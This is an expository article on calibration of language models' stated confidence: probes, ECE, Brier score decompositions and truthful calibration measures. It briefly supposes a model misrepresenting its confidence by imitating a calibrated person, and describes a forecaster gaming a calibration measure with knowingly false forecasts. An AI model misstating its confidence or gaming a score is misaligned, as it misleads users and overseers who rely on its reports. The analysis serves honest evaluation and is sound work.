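# When calibrated confidence must depend on a language model's internal credence

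## Stated confidence, internal credence and calibration

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and add how likely the answer is to be right, as in "Canberra, 90% sure." That number is the model's stated confidence. People who rely on such answers want the numbers to be calibrated, so that answers given at 90% turn out right about nine times in ten. Many researchers also want the number to reflect how sure the model itself is. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and a model's internal credence is the degree of belief one attributes to the model, whatever its output contains. Whether a model must use its internal credence to score well on calibration depends on how calibration is measured.

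### How a model produces an answer and a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking a model who directed *Fight Club*. The first pick might be "David", and the next, with "David" added to the input, might be "Fincher".

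A model generates a stated confidence through the same loop. When the user asks for a percentage, the model continues the text with "90" and then "%". Nothing in the procedure guarantees that these tokens reflect an internal measure of confidence, though training may have produced such a link. The number is also sampled, so the same request might produce 85% or 95% the next time. For that reason, Keeling and Street deny that a single report can directly indicate a credence, even if the model has one.

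Although a model already computes probabilities, researchers ask it for a number because those probabilities are for words rather than claims. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each one may get a low probability, however certain the claim is. When a person calls a vaccine likely to work, that likelihood concerns the vaccine, regardless of how the sentence is worded.

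A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them using the surrounding tokens. These intermediate numbers are the hidden activations. Anyone who has the model's files can record them and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the recorded activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* how the method spread through studies of grammar, which tried to recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a single layer.

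Probes can also be used to predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded six models' activations at the last token of each question, before the model answered, and then graded the answers. For each probe, they averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and took the direction from the average for wrong answers to the average for right answers. A new question's score is its position along that direction. Probes built on trivia questions also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not on grade-school mathematics problems.

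Such a probe score is an internal signal, meaning a measurable quantity inside the model, or in its repeated answers, that carries information about whether the model is right. An internal signal may not be a credence. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Different ways of measuring credences may also give different results.

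### What calibration, ECE and the Brier score measure

Calibration comes from weather forecasting. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not thereby wrong. What counts is the long run: of all the days with an 80% forecast, about 80% should be wet. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, put this formally. For a model that answers questions, write r for the stated confidence and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reports are calibrated if, for every value of r that the model uses,

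P(y = 1 | r) = r.

This is a property of a collection of answers. No single answer can have it or lack it.

With a finite number of answers, one has to group similar reports into bins. Silva Filho and colleagues take 123 rain forecasts from a table published in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% bin, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. The expected calibration error (ECE) combines such gaps into one number. It is the average distance between mean stated confidence and observed accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of answers, and a perfect score is zero. The result depends on the choice of bins, because errors can cancel out within wide bins, and narrow bins can hold too few answers to estimate accuracy reliably.

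*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies a small model that attaches a probability to each of its forecasts. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. The stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on the model's activations. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Stated confidence can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well and still be poorly calibrated.

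The Brier score scores each answer separately and averages the results. Each answer's score is (r − y)², where r is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, so a right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01 and a wrong one at 0.9 scores 0.81. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a score of zero. Someone who calls fair coin tosses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25 on every toss. The score also improves with refinement, which is how well the stated confidences separate answers that are likely right from answers that are likely wrong. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right.

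### Two standards for one number

The outcome standard compares a model's stated confidence with what happened. Calibration, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score all use this standard, and none of their formulas includes the model's internal credence, meaning its own degree of belief. The credence standard compares stated confidence with that internal credence, and a report is sincere when the two are equal.

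The distinction between honesty and truthfulness is well established for statements without numbers. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful, but a truthful system may not be honest, because it could state only truths without believing them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, defines truthfulness and honesty within a mathematical model of an agent and its environment. In this model, an answer is truthful if it matches the variable's true value, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. The paper adds that an agent can always be honest, even with limited knowledge, but may not be able to be truthful.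 The same distinction applies to stated probabilities. A person who overrates their memory can sincerely report 90% confidence and be right 70% of the time.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual calibration, the agreement of expressed confidence with accuracy, from faithful calibration, its agreement with the model's own uncertainty. To measure faithful calibration, the paper splits a response into assertions and has another model rate, from 0 to 1, how decisively the response words each one. It estimates the model's confidence in each assertion from how many of 20 further answers support it. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and estimated confidence. Across the paper's experiments, leading methods for improving factual calibration mostly failed to improve faithful calibration and could make it worse. This is some evidence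 that the two kinds of calibration differ in practice, provided one accepts agreement among repeated answers as a measure of the model's confidence.

Developers tend to want a model's stated confidence to be calibrated and to match its internal credence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has an item headed "Calibrated", in which Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. A model with mistaken credences cannot satisfy both requests until it corrects its credences.

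The credence standard is much harder to apply because it requires measuring the model's credence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. It is also disputed whether sincerity is enough for honesty. According to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), people can be dishonest while saying only what they believe, for example by withholding information that the conversation calls for. Here, "sincere" means only that the stated number equals the credence.

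While arguing that models should learn to state their confidence, Lin and colleagues wrote that a well-calibrated model can still be dishonest in a sense, since it could become calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual" whose beliefs it does not share. For example, a model might reproduce a careful physician's answers together with her percentages. If she is right on 80% of the answers she marks 80%, the model will also be right on 80% of those answers, whatever credences it may have.

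However, the model would have to copy human answers as well as human percentages. GPT-3, the model in their study, beat most people on a computer security quiz and did much worse than people at sums like 2 × 3 × 7, so human percentages attached to GPT-3's own answers would have been badly calibrated. Lin and colleagues also qualified their remark, adding that if GPT-3 became well calibrated on diverse questions after their training, it would be unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. This is consistent with the remark, which claims only that misrepresentation is possible. The worry makes sense only if the model has a credence to misreport, and Keeling and Street cite the remark as a sign that researchers mean their talk of credences literally.

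### Grades of tracking

To say that a report "tracks" credence can mean three things of different strength: correlation, causal dependence or equality.

Reports correlate with credence if they tend to be higher on questions where the credence is higher. This can happen even if the credence has no effect on the reports. Suppose obscure topics lower the model's credence and separately prompt the cautious phrasing that people use about such topics. Report and credence will then rise and fall together. A probe cannot rule this out because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, one can successfully train a probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

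Stated confidence causally depends on credence if changing the credence, while holding the question and answer fixed, would change the stated confidence. Testing this requires an intervention. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) copied activations from the line break after an answer the model had rated low into a run where it had rated a different answer high. The stated confidence in the second run fell, although its question and answer had not changed. One token later, a probe could still decode the confidence, but interventions there had no effect. The experiment shows that an internal signal affected the stated confidence, but calling that signal a credence requires further argument.

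Equality means that the report matches the credence on every question, which makes every report sincere. A model's reports could correlate perfectly with its credences, and depend fully on them, without equalling them. If the model always subtracted 0.2 from its credence before reporting, every change in credence would change the report, but no report would be sincere. Its score on the faithfulness measure of Liu and colleagues would be 0.8. Equality also does not prove dependence. If a model had a credence of 0.7 in all its answers and wrote "70%" out of an unrelated habit, its reports would be sincere only by coincidence.

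### A model with two topics and two kinds of recall

An invented case lets us compare the tests exactly. A model answers 1,000 questions, 500 on geography and 500 on medicine. In each topic, half the questions produce strong recall and half weak. Recall is an internal signal that someone with access to the model's activations could measure, while the topic is a public feature that anyone can identify by reading the question.

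| Topic | Recall | Questions | Answers that are right | Internal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | strong | 250 | 95% | 0.9 |
| Geography | weak | 250 | 65% | 0.5 |
| Medicine | strong | 250 | 70% | 0.9 |
| Medicine | weak | 250 | 10% | 0.5 |

The credences are stipulated, which avoids the problem of measuring them. They depend on recall but not on topic. In both topics, they are higher when recall is strong, and the model is in fact right more often then. As probabilities, they are always too low in geography and too high in medicine. When recall on a medical question is weak, the model has a credence of 50% in an answer that is wrong 90% of the time.

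A policy for stating confidence could use the topic, the recall, both or neither. Under the credence standard, a sincere report states the model's credence, which is 0.9 when recall is strong and 0.5 when it is weak, so it must vary with recall. But a report that uses recall is not necessarily sincere. A policy that stated 0.95 for geography and 0.70 for medicine when recall was strong would use recall and match the outcomes, even though neither number would be the model's credence.

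The outcome standard does not refer to recall, so it can require the reports to depend on recall only indirectly, through how a particular test treats right and wrong answers. The tests that might do this include calibration over all 1,000 answers, calibration within each topic, a low ECE and the best attainable Brier score, and their requirements differ.

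## Why calibration alone does not require any internal signal

Calibration over all of a model's answers is the least demanding of these tests. A model can pass it by stating the right success rate for each group of questions, without using any internal signal that varies from one question to the next.

### The group-average theorem

Sort the questions into groups in any way at all, and let G be the group that a question falls in. Let Y be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Now give every question the success rate of its group as its report:

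R = E[Y | G].

The right-hand side is the average of Y over the questions in group G. The theorem is that such a group-average report is always perfectly calibrated:

E[Y | R] = R.

Because Y is either 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a correct answer, so this is the earlier definition of calibration in different notation.

Reports are calibrated if each question's report is the success rate of its group. The questions that receive a report of 0.7 may come from one group or several, but each of those groups has a success rate of 70%, so the questions pooled together do too. In symbols, R = E[Y | G] is a function of G, so E[Y | R] = E[E[Y | G] | R] = E[R | R] = R.

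The proof holds for any grouping of the questions, whether by topic, by first letter, or all in a single group. Conversely, if a set of reports is calibrated, grouping the questions by the report they received makes each report equal to the success rate of its group. Every calibrated report is therefore a group-average report for some grouping, but calibration does not determine which grouping.

In the example with two topics and two kinds of recall, the model gets 600 of its 1,000 answers right, so reporting 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of exactly zero. The model gets 80% right in geography and 40% in medicine, so reporting those rates by topic is also perfectly calibrated. Reporting the success rate for each combination of topic and recall (95%, 65%, 70% and 10%) is perfectly calibrated too, but only this third policy uses recall.

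The topic policy's reports are uncorrelated with the model's credences, because each topic has the same mix of strong and weak recall. Changing the model's credence in an answer would not change the report either. Unlike the topic policy, the sincere policy is miscalibrated. It reports the model's credence, which is 0.9 when recall is strong and 0.5 when recall is weak, but the model is right only 82.5% and 37.5% of the time, respectively. The sincere reports are therefore too high by 7.5 and 12.5 points and have an ECE of 0.10.

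A group-average report still depends on the model's own success rates. A model that was better at geography would need to report a number higher than 80%. But someone can find that number by grading a sample of the model's answers, without looking inside the model.

Statisticians have long known that calibration alone does not require any internal signal. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, remarked that a weather forecaster who always gave the long-term frequency of rain would be calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, describe calibration as relative to the information that a predictor retains. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, and a constant report of 50% is perfectly calibrated but loses refinement.

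### Why measured error can favour the less informative report

So far the informative and uninformative reports have scored equally well on calibration, but on a finite set of answers the uninformative one can score better. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows this with T questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One predictor always reports 0.5, and the other reports the exact true probability of each question.

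The constant predictor puts every question in one group. About half the answers turn out right, and the average gap between that share and 0.5 shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, it is about 0.013.

The truthful predictor almost never reports the same number twice, so each report forms its own group with a single outcome. If the report is 0.6, the observed frequency in its group is either 0 or 1, and the gap is 0.6 or 0.4. Since all the reports lie between 1/3 and 2/3, no gap is smaller than 1/3. The measured ECE averages about 0.48, and adding more questions does not reduce it. A miscalibrated predictor that always reports 0.55 gets a much lower ECE than the truthful one.

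Binning similar reports together reduces the problem but does not remove it. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), with n answers in m bins, the truthful predictor has a sampling error of order √(m/n), compared with 1/√n for a constant predictor. With ten bins, the truthful predictor's error is roughly three times as large as the constant predictor's.

Hartline and colleagues also prove the stronger result that replacing every report in a set with the average of them all never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes were. This holds for ECE, its binned versions and several smoother measures. ECE cannot rise because errors can cancel out when groups merge, as they do within wide bins, so the combined gap is never larger than the sum of the separate ones. A developer who chose between policies only by their measured ECE would therefore always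 have a reason to prefer the one whose reports vary least.

### What a truthful measure of calibration can do

In this literature, a calibration measure is "truthful" if a predictor minimises its expected error by reporting the true probabilities. *Truthful AI* uses the word to describe systems instead.

Hartline and colleagues construct a truthful measure for the case where the outcomes are independent and the predictor makes all its reports before seeing any of them. Their averaged two-bin calibration error works as follows:

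1. Pick a threshold q at random between 0 and 1, and split the answers into those with reports below q and those with reports of q or more.
2. In each of the two bins, add up r − y, the report minus the outcome, over all the answers, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average the result over all possible thresholds.

The important difference from a binned ECE with squared gaps is that nobody divides by the number of answers in each bin. Even a perfect predictor's totals will not be zero, because the outcomes are random. For independent outcomes, however, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so this random part comes to the same amount however the reports divide the answers into bins. The expected error is

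(error computed with the true probabilities p in place of the outcomes) + (1/T²) Σ p(1 − p).

The first term is never negative, and it is zero when the reports equal the true probabilities. The second term does not depend on the reports. A predictor therefore gains nothing by merging its bins.

The table applies both measures to the two-topic example, for 1,000 new questions drawn at random from the same mix. The first column of numbers gives the error that an evaluator with unlimited data would find. The other two give averages over many such draws.

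| Policy | True ECE | Measured ECE | Two-bin error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.012 | 0.00024 |
| 80% or 40%, by topic | 0 | 0.016 | 0.00020 |
| The four true success rates | 0 | 0.018 | 0.00014 |
| Sincere report, 90% or 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0083 |

Measured ECE ranks the three calibrated policies from least to most informative, and the two-bin error reverses the order. But the differences in the last column are tiny, and the errors themselves approach zero as the sample grows. Hartline and colleagues prove that the expected two-bin error of any calibrated predictor is its Brier score divided by T, the number of questions. With 100,000 questions, the expected error would be 0.0000024 for the constant report and 0.0000014 for the four true rates.

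A calibration measure should be complete, meaning that a calibrated predictor's error goes to zero as the sample grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated predictor's error does not. A predictor that always reports the base rate is calibrated, so every complete measure must give it a perfect score in the limit. Squared error keeps penalising this predictor however large the sample becomes, so it is not a complete measure of calibration.

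Truthfulness is harder to achieve when a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the notion of truthfulness for this setting and found that all existing calibration measures were far from truthful. One of its examples, retold in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026), has three blocks of equal length, say 100 days each. In the first block, a fair coin toss decides each day whether it rains. It never rains in the second block and always rains in the third. The forecaster knows all this in advance.

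Suppose it rains on 54 of the first 100 days. A truthful forecaster who said 50% on each of those days has a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster with the same record can remove the error by stating a probability they know is wrong, saying 50% on eight later days that are certain to be dry. The 50% forecasts then cover 108 days, 54 of them wet, so the calibration error is exactly zero.

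Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure fully removes such incentives in the sequential setting, although they construct measures that come very close. The setting of Hartline and colleagues better fits a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation, because the model has no running record to repair.

### The Bayesian who expects to be calibrated

A classic theorem by Dawid does connect credence with calibration. It concerns a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who updates them on everything observed so far. Each day the forecaster sincerely states a probability of rain for the next day. A tester selects some of the days, deciding on each one before its weather is known. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the selection goes on without end, the difference between the share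 of rainy days and the average forecast on those days will shrink to zero. For example, if the tester selects the days with forecasts near 30%, the forecaster must expect rain on about 30% of them.

The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own beliefs, the next forecast error has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened before. The errors therefore don't tend to build up in one direction, and their average goes to zero.

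But in this theorem, only the forecaster is certain of being calibrated. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, expects to be perfectly calibrated, and will soon be proved wrong. Dawid found the result troubling because a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, and so cannot treat even a terrible record as a reason to adjust later forecasts.

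The theorem therefore gives sincere forecasters a reason to expect calibration but does not guarantee it. It also does not imply that a calibrated forecaster is sincere or has any beliefs about the weather.

### Calibrated forecasts without knowledge of the process

The group-average report requires knowing each group's success rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that much about the process. The paper treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, which picks the sequence of wet and dry days and may choose it to make the forecaster miscalibrated.

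A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game. Oakes (1985) gave a counterexample for any such rule, and *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives a simple version. If Nature can see or work out the forecast in advance, it can send rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

Foster and Vohra let the forecaster choose forecasts partly at random, so that an adversary who chooses the outcomes can know the method but not the next draw. The forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on every possible sequence of outcomes.

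*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) sets out a short proof of this result using the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The proof fixes the number of days and restricts the forecasts to a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy, including any randomness in it, could work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest value on the grid, and be almost calibrated. So the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy that Nature might adopt. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of Nature's strategies, without knowing which one Nature has adopted. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1.

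Such a forecaster uses only the past record and random numbers. The stated probability depends partly on a random draw, so it need not be anyone's degree of belief about tomorrow's weather. Looking back in *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra concluded that the calibration criterion cannot distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true probabilities. They also describe a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a finite number of forecasts and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass it, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass it with the same probability.

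Measuring the gap between forecasts and frequencies in another way also does not make calibration require an internal signal. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a procedure calibrated by the usual squared gap is also calibrated by the corresponding gap for every bounded proper scoring rule.

### Learning the averages and keeping up with drift

The group-average theorem assumes the success rates are known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from graded answers, and they may change when the developer updates the model or users start asking different questions. One might therefore object that a model can stay calibrated only by using its own uncertainty.

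Estimating a stable rate is easy. Dawid considers a forecaster who has seen r successes in n trials and reports (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the next one. After 41 right answers to 50 geography questions, the report would be 42/52, or 81%. Dawid derives the rule from a model of independent trials with a constant success rate, but shows that the reports are calibrated whenever the observed frequency settles to a limit, even if that model is false. With a true rate of 80% and 100 graded answers, the typical sampling error is about four points. Dividing the same answers among more groups increases the error, which is a reason to use coarse groups, and so less information.

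Drift in the model's accuracy is a more serious problem. Suppose the model gets 40% of its first 500 medical answers right and, after an update, 70% of the next 500. A running average starts the second half at 40% and reaches only 55% by the end, so it is too low throughout. Foster and Hart show that, under any proper scoring rule that changes smoothly with the forecast, running averages do no worse in the long run than the best fixed number for each group, chosen in hindsight. But if the accuracy has changed, that fixed number may itself be a poor forecast. Foster and Vohra's randomised forecasts can handle any drift, even if an adversary chooses it, but the method needs many forecasts and must receive the outcome of each before making the next.

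A model that receives no feedback after training cannot use any of these methods and has to rely on the rates it learned. An internal signal can then be useful. Suppose geography questions become more obscure, so that recall is weak on 80% of them instead of half. The success rate in geography falls from 80% to 71%, so a policy that reports 80% for every geography question is now nine points too high. A policy that reports 95% for strong recall and 65% for weak recall remains calibrated, because the shift changed only how often each kind of recall occurs.

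A different shift would make that policy miscalibrated too. If medical guidelines changed and the model's strong recall in medicine became right only half the time, a report of 70% would be 20 points too high. Someone has to learn from graded answers how often strong recall, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, is right, just as they would for a topic, and that rate can go out of date in the same way. The same problem arises between subjects, as when the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not carry over to mathematics.

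## When ignoring internal signals costs score

A policy that ignores everything inside the model can be perfectly calibrated and still get a worse Brier score than one that uses an internal signal. In the example with two topics and two kinds of recall, reporting 60% for every answer scores 0.24. Reporting each topic's success rate scores 0.20, and reporting the success rate for each combination of topic and recall scores 0.14375. All three policies are perfectly calibrated, so the differences must come from something else that the Brier score measures.

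### Three parts of the Brier score

Take a group of questions that the model gets right at a rate q, and suppose it reports r for each of them. A right answer costs (1 − r)² and a wrong one costs r², so the expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared distance between the report and the success rate. The second remains even if the report is exactly q.

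Let X be the public features of a question, such as its topic, and Z an internal signal, such as recall. As before, Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let Q = E[Y | X, Z] be the success rate among questions with the same public features and signal. The report R may depend on X, Z and random numbers unrelated to whether the answer is right. Let C = E[Y | R] be the success rate among questions that receive the same report.

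Questions with different success rates can receive the same report. Among those questions, C is the average of Q, so the average squared distance from R to Q splits into the squared distance from R to C and the average squared distance from C to Q. Over all questions, this gives

E[(R − Y)²] = E[(R − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first part is calibration error. The second is the information lost when the report treats questions alike even though X and Z together could distinguish them. The third is the uncertainty that remains for anyone who knows only X and Z. In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) uses the established term "grouping loss" for the second part and warns that people calibrating a classifier easily overlook it.

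| Policy | Calibration error | Information lost | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.09625 | 0.14375 | 0.24 |
| 80% or 40%, by topic | 0 | 0.05625 | 0.14375 | 0.20 |
| Sincere report, 90% or 50% | 0.010625 | 0.045625 | 0.14375 | 0.20 |
| 82.5% or 37.5%, by recall | 0 | 0.045625 | 0.14375 | 0.189375 |
| The four true success rates | 0 | 0 | 0.14375 | 0.14375 |

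The sincere report loses less information than the topic averages, but its miscalibration brings it to the same Brier score. A developer who had graded enough answers could relabel the sincere report's 90% as 82.5% and its 50% as 37.5%, which gives the fourth policy in the table. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that such relabelling can remove only the calibration error. It cannot separate strong recall in geography from strong recall in medicine, because the sincere report gives both the same confidence.

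Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that relabelling each report with the success rate of the answers that received it lowers the Brier score by the calibration error. For the sincere report, that error is 0.20 − 0.189375 = 0.010625.

Allan Murphy, the "Murphy" of that title, published the best-known version of the split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The split starts with the score for always reporting the overall success rate. That score is 0.24 here. It then adds the calibration error and subtracts the resolution, which is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the success rates C across the answers. The topic averages have a resolution of 0.04, so their score is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

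The split also applies to scores other than the Brier score. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves that any strictly proper score for yes-or-no events divides into a calibration part and a refinement part. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends Murphy's three terms to events with any finite number of outcomes.

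Foster and Hart (2023) argue in *Calibeating* that expertise should be judged by the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. The Brier score also measures how well the forecaster sorts cases into groups with similar outcomes.

### The cost of leaving out a signal

The remaining uncertainty, E[Q(1 − Q)], is the same whatever the model reports. The other two parts add up to E[(R − Q)²], which is zero only if the report equals Q on essentially every question. The best report is therefore

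R = E[Y | X, Z],

and no other report does equally well. Bröcker proves the same for every strictly proper score.

By the same argument, the best report for a policy that ignores Z is E[Y | X], the success rate given the public features alone. The difference between the two scores is the cost of ignoring Z:

E[(E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | X])²] = E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)].

To compute it, one holds the public features fixed, measures the variance in the success rate across values of the signal, and averages that variance over all questions. The success rates in geography are 95% and 65%, each 15 points from the topic's average, so the variance is 0.0225. In medicine they are 70% and 10%, each 30 points from the average, so the variance is 0.09. The two variances average 0.05625, which equals the gap between 0.20 and 0.14375.

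The logarithmic score, or log score, is the negative logarithm of the probability a report gave to what happened, so lower is better. Ignoring Z raises the average log score by I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information. This is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. With natural logarithms, the constant report in the example scores 0.673, the topic averages 0.587 and the four true rates 0.445, so ignoring recall raises the score by about 0.14. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive both formulas from a single rule for comparing two levels of information, one of which includes the other.

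The log score and the Brier score can rank imperfect policies differently. The sincere report has a log score of 0.592, slightly worse than the topic averages, but their Brier scores are equal. Bröcker suspected that such disagreements would arise when neither forecaster's information includes the other's, as is the case here because the sincere report uses recall and the other policy uses topic.

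Under both scores, ignoring Z leaves the expected score unchanged exactly when E[Y | X, Z] = E[Y | X], that is, when Z adds no information about correctness once X is known. This can hold even if Z predicts correctness very well on its own. If recall were strong on every geography question and weak on every medical one, it would predict correctness as well as the topic does, but it would add no information once the topic was known.

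A signal that predicts nothing alone can also be useful when combined with the topic. Suppose the model is right on 90% of geography questions and 10% of medicine questions when the signal is high, the reverse when it is low, and all four combinations of signal and topic are equally common. Neither the signal nor the topic alone predicts success, since the model is right half the time at either signal value and in either topic. Using both lowers the best achievable Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. An evaluator who tested the signal without conditioning on topic would wrongly dismiss it.

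Under these formulas, whether a report must use an internal signal therefore depends on whether real models have signals that add to what an outsider can predict, which is an empirical question.

### Results that public features alone cannot produce

The formula for how much ignoring Z worsens the expected score also lets us infer, from a good enough score, that a policy uses Z. A policy that uses only X, and perhaps some random numbers, cannot have a better expected score than E[Y | X], which is worse than the optimum by exactly that amount. So any policy whose expected score is closer to the optimum than that must depend on Z. In the example, any policy that uses only topic and recall and has an expected score below 0.20 must use recall.

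A policy's score also gives a lower bound on how much its reports vary with the signal. Suppose a policy scores 0.15, which is 0.00625 above the optimum. The root-mean-square variation of the success rates within topics is √0.05625, or about 24 points. The root-mean-square difference between the reports and the success rates is √0.00625, or about 8 points. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square variation of the reports within topics must be at least the difference between these, about 16 points.

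A report can depend on recall and still score poorly. The sincere report depends entirely on recall and scores exactly 0.20, no better than a policy that ignores recall. A good score also doesn't show that a report is sincere, because none of the four true success rates equals the model's credence.

This test requires knowing how well public features can predict correctness. An evaluator who overlooked topic would think 0.24 was the best score possible without internal signals, and would conclude that the topic policy, at 0.20, must be using them. Sampling error is a smaller problem in this example, because with 1,000 graded answers, the gap of 0.056 between the topic averages and the four true rates has a standard error of about 0.006.

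A second test uses the spread of the reports. Suppose that a policy is calibrated and uses only X. Because it is calibrated, each of its reports equals the success rate of the questions that receive it. Because it uses only X, that success rate is an average of values of E[Y | X]. Averaging cannot increase variance, so

Var(R) ≤ Var(E[Y | X]).

A calibrated report whose variance exceeds the limit must use more than X. In the example, the limit is 0.04, since the topic averages of 80% and 40% each lie 20 points from the mean. The calibrated policy that reports 82.5% or 37.5% depending on recall has a variance of about 0.051, so it must use something besides topic.

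The test works only for calibrated reports. If a model stated 100% for every geography question and 0% for every medical one, its reports would have a variance of 0.25 even though it used only the topic. For calibrated reports, the Brier score is 0.24 minus the variance, so a variance above 0.04 is equivalent to a score below 0.20.

The variance limit can miss reports that use a signal on only a few questions. Suppose a model reports 95% on 100 of the geography questions with strong recall and about 56% on the other 900. These reports are calibrated, and their variance is only 0.014. But a calibrated report based on topic alone cannot exceed 80%, since it must be a weighted average of 80% and 40%. A calibrated report of 95% therefore shows that the model used something besides topic.

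Both tests follow from the way DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters. They call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if adding randomness to A's forecasts can produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's. By a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, this holds exactly when the average of c(report) is at least as high for A as for B, for every continuous convex function c. The best report from public features, E[Y | X], is at least as refined as any other calibrated report that uses only those features, so every such function gives a test. Squaring the report gives the variance limit, and counting only the amount by which a report exceeds 80% gives the ceiling.

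### Four conditions

A model that gets the best score it can will make its reports depend on an internal signal under the following conditions.

1. The score is strictly proper. Suppose a developer used the plain distance |r − y| instead of its square. The best report would then be 100% whenever the success rate was above one half. Every geography question would get 100%, whatever the recall, even though recall separates answers that are right 95% of the time from answers that are right 65% of the time.

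2. The signal carries residual information. Among questions with the same public features, the success rate has to differ with the value of the signal. Otherwise the cost of ignoring it is zero.

3. The model can learn the mapping from features and signal to success rates. In the example, strong recall means 95% in one topic and 70% in the other. A model that could learn only one number for strong recall and one for weak recall would get no further than 0.189.

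4. The scale of permitted reports is fine enough. If the model could state only 25% or 75%, its best report for geography would be 75% for both kinds of recall, because both success rates are closer to 75%.

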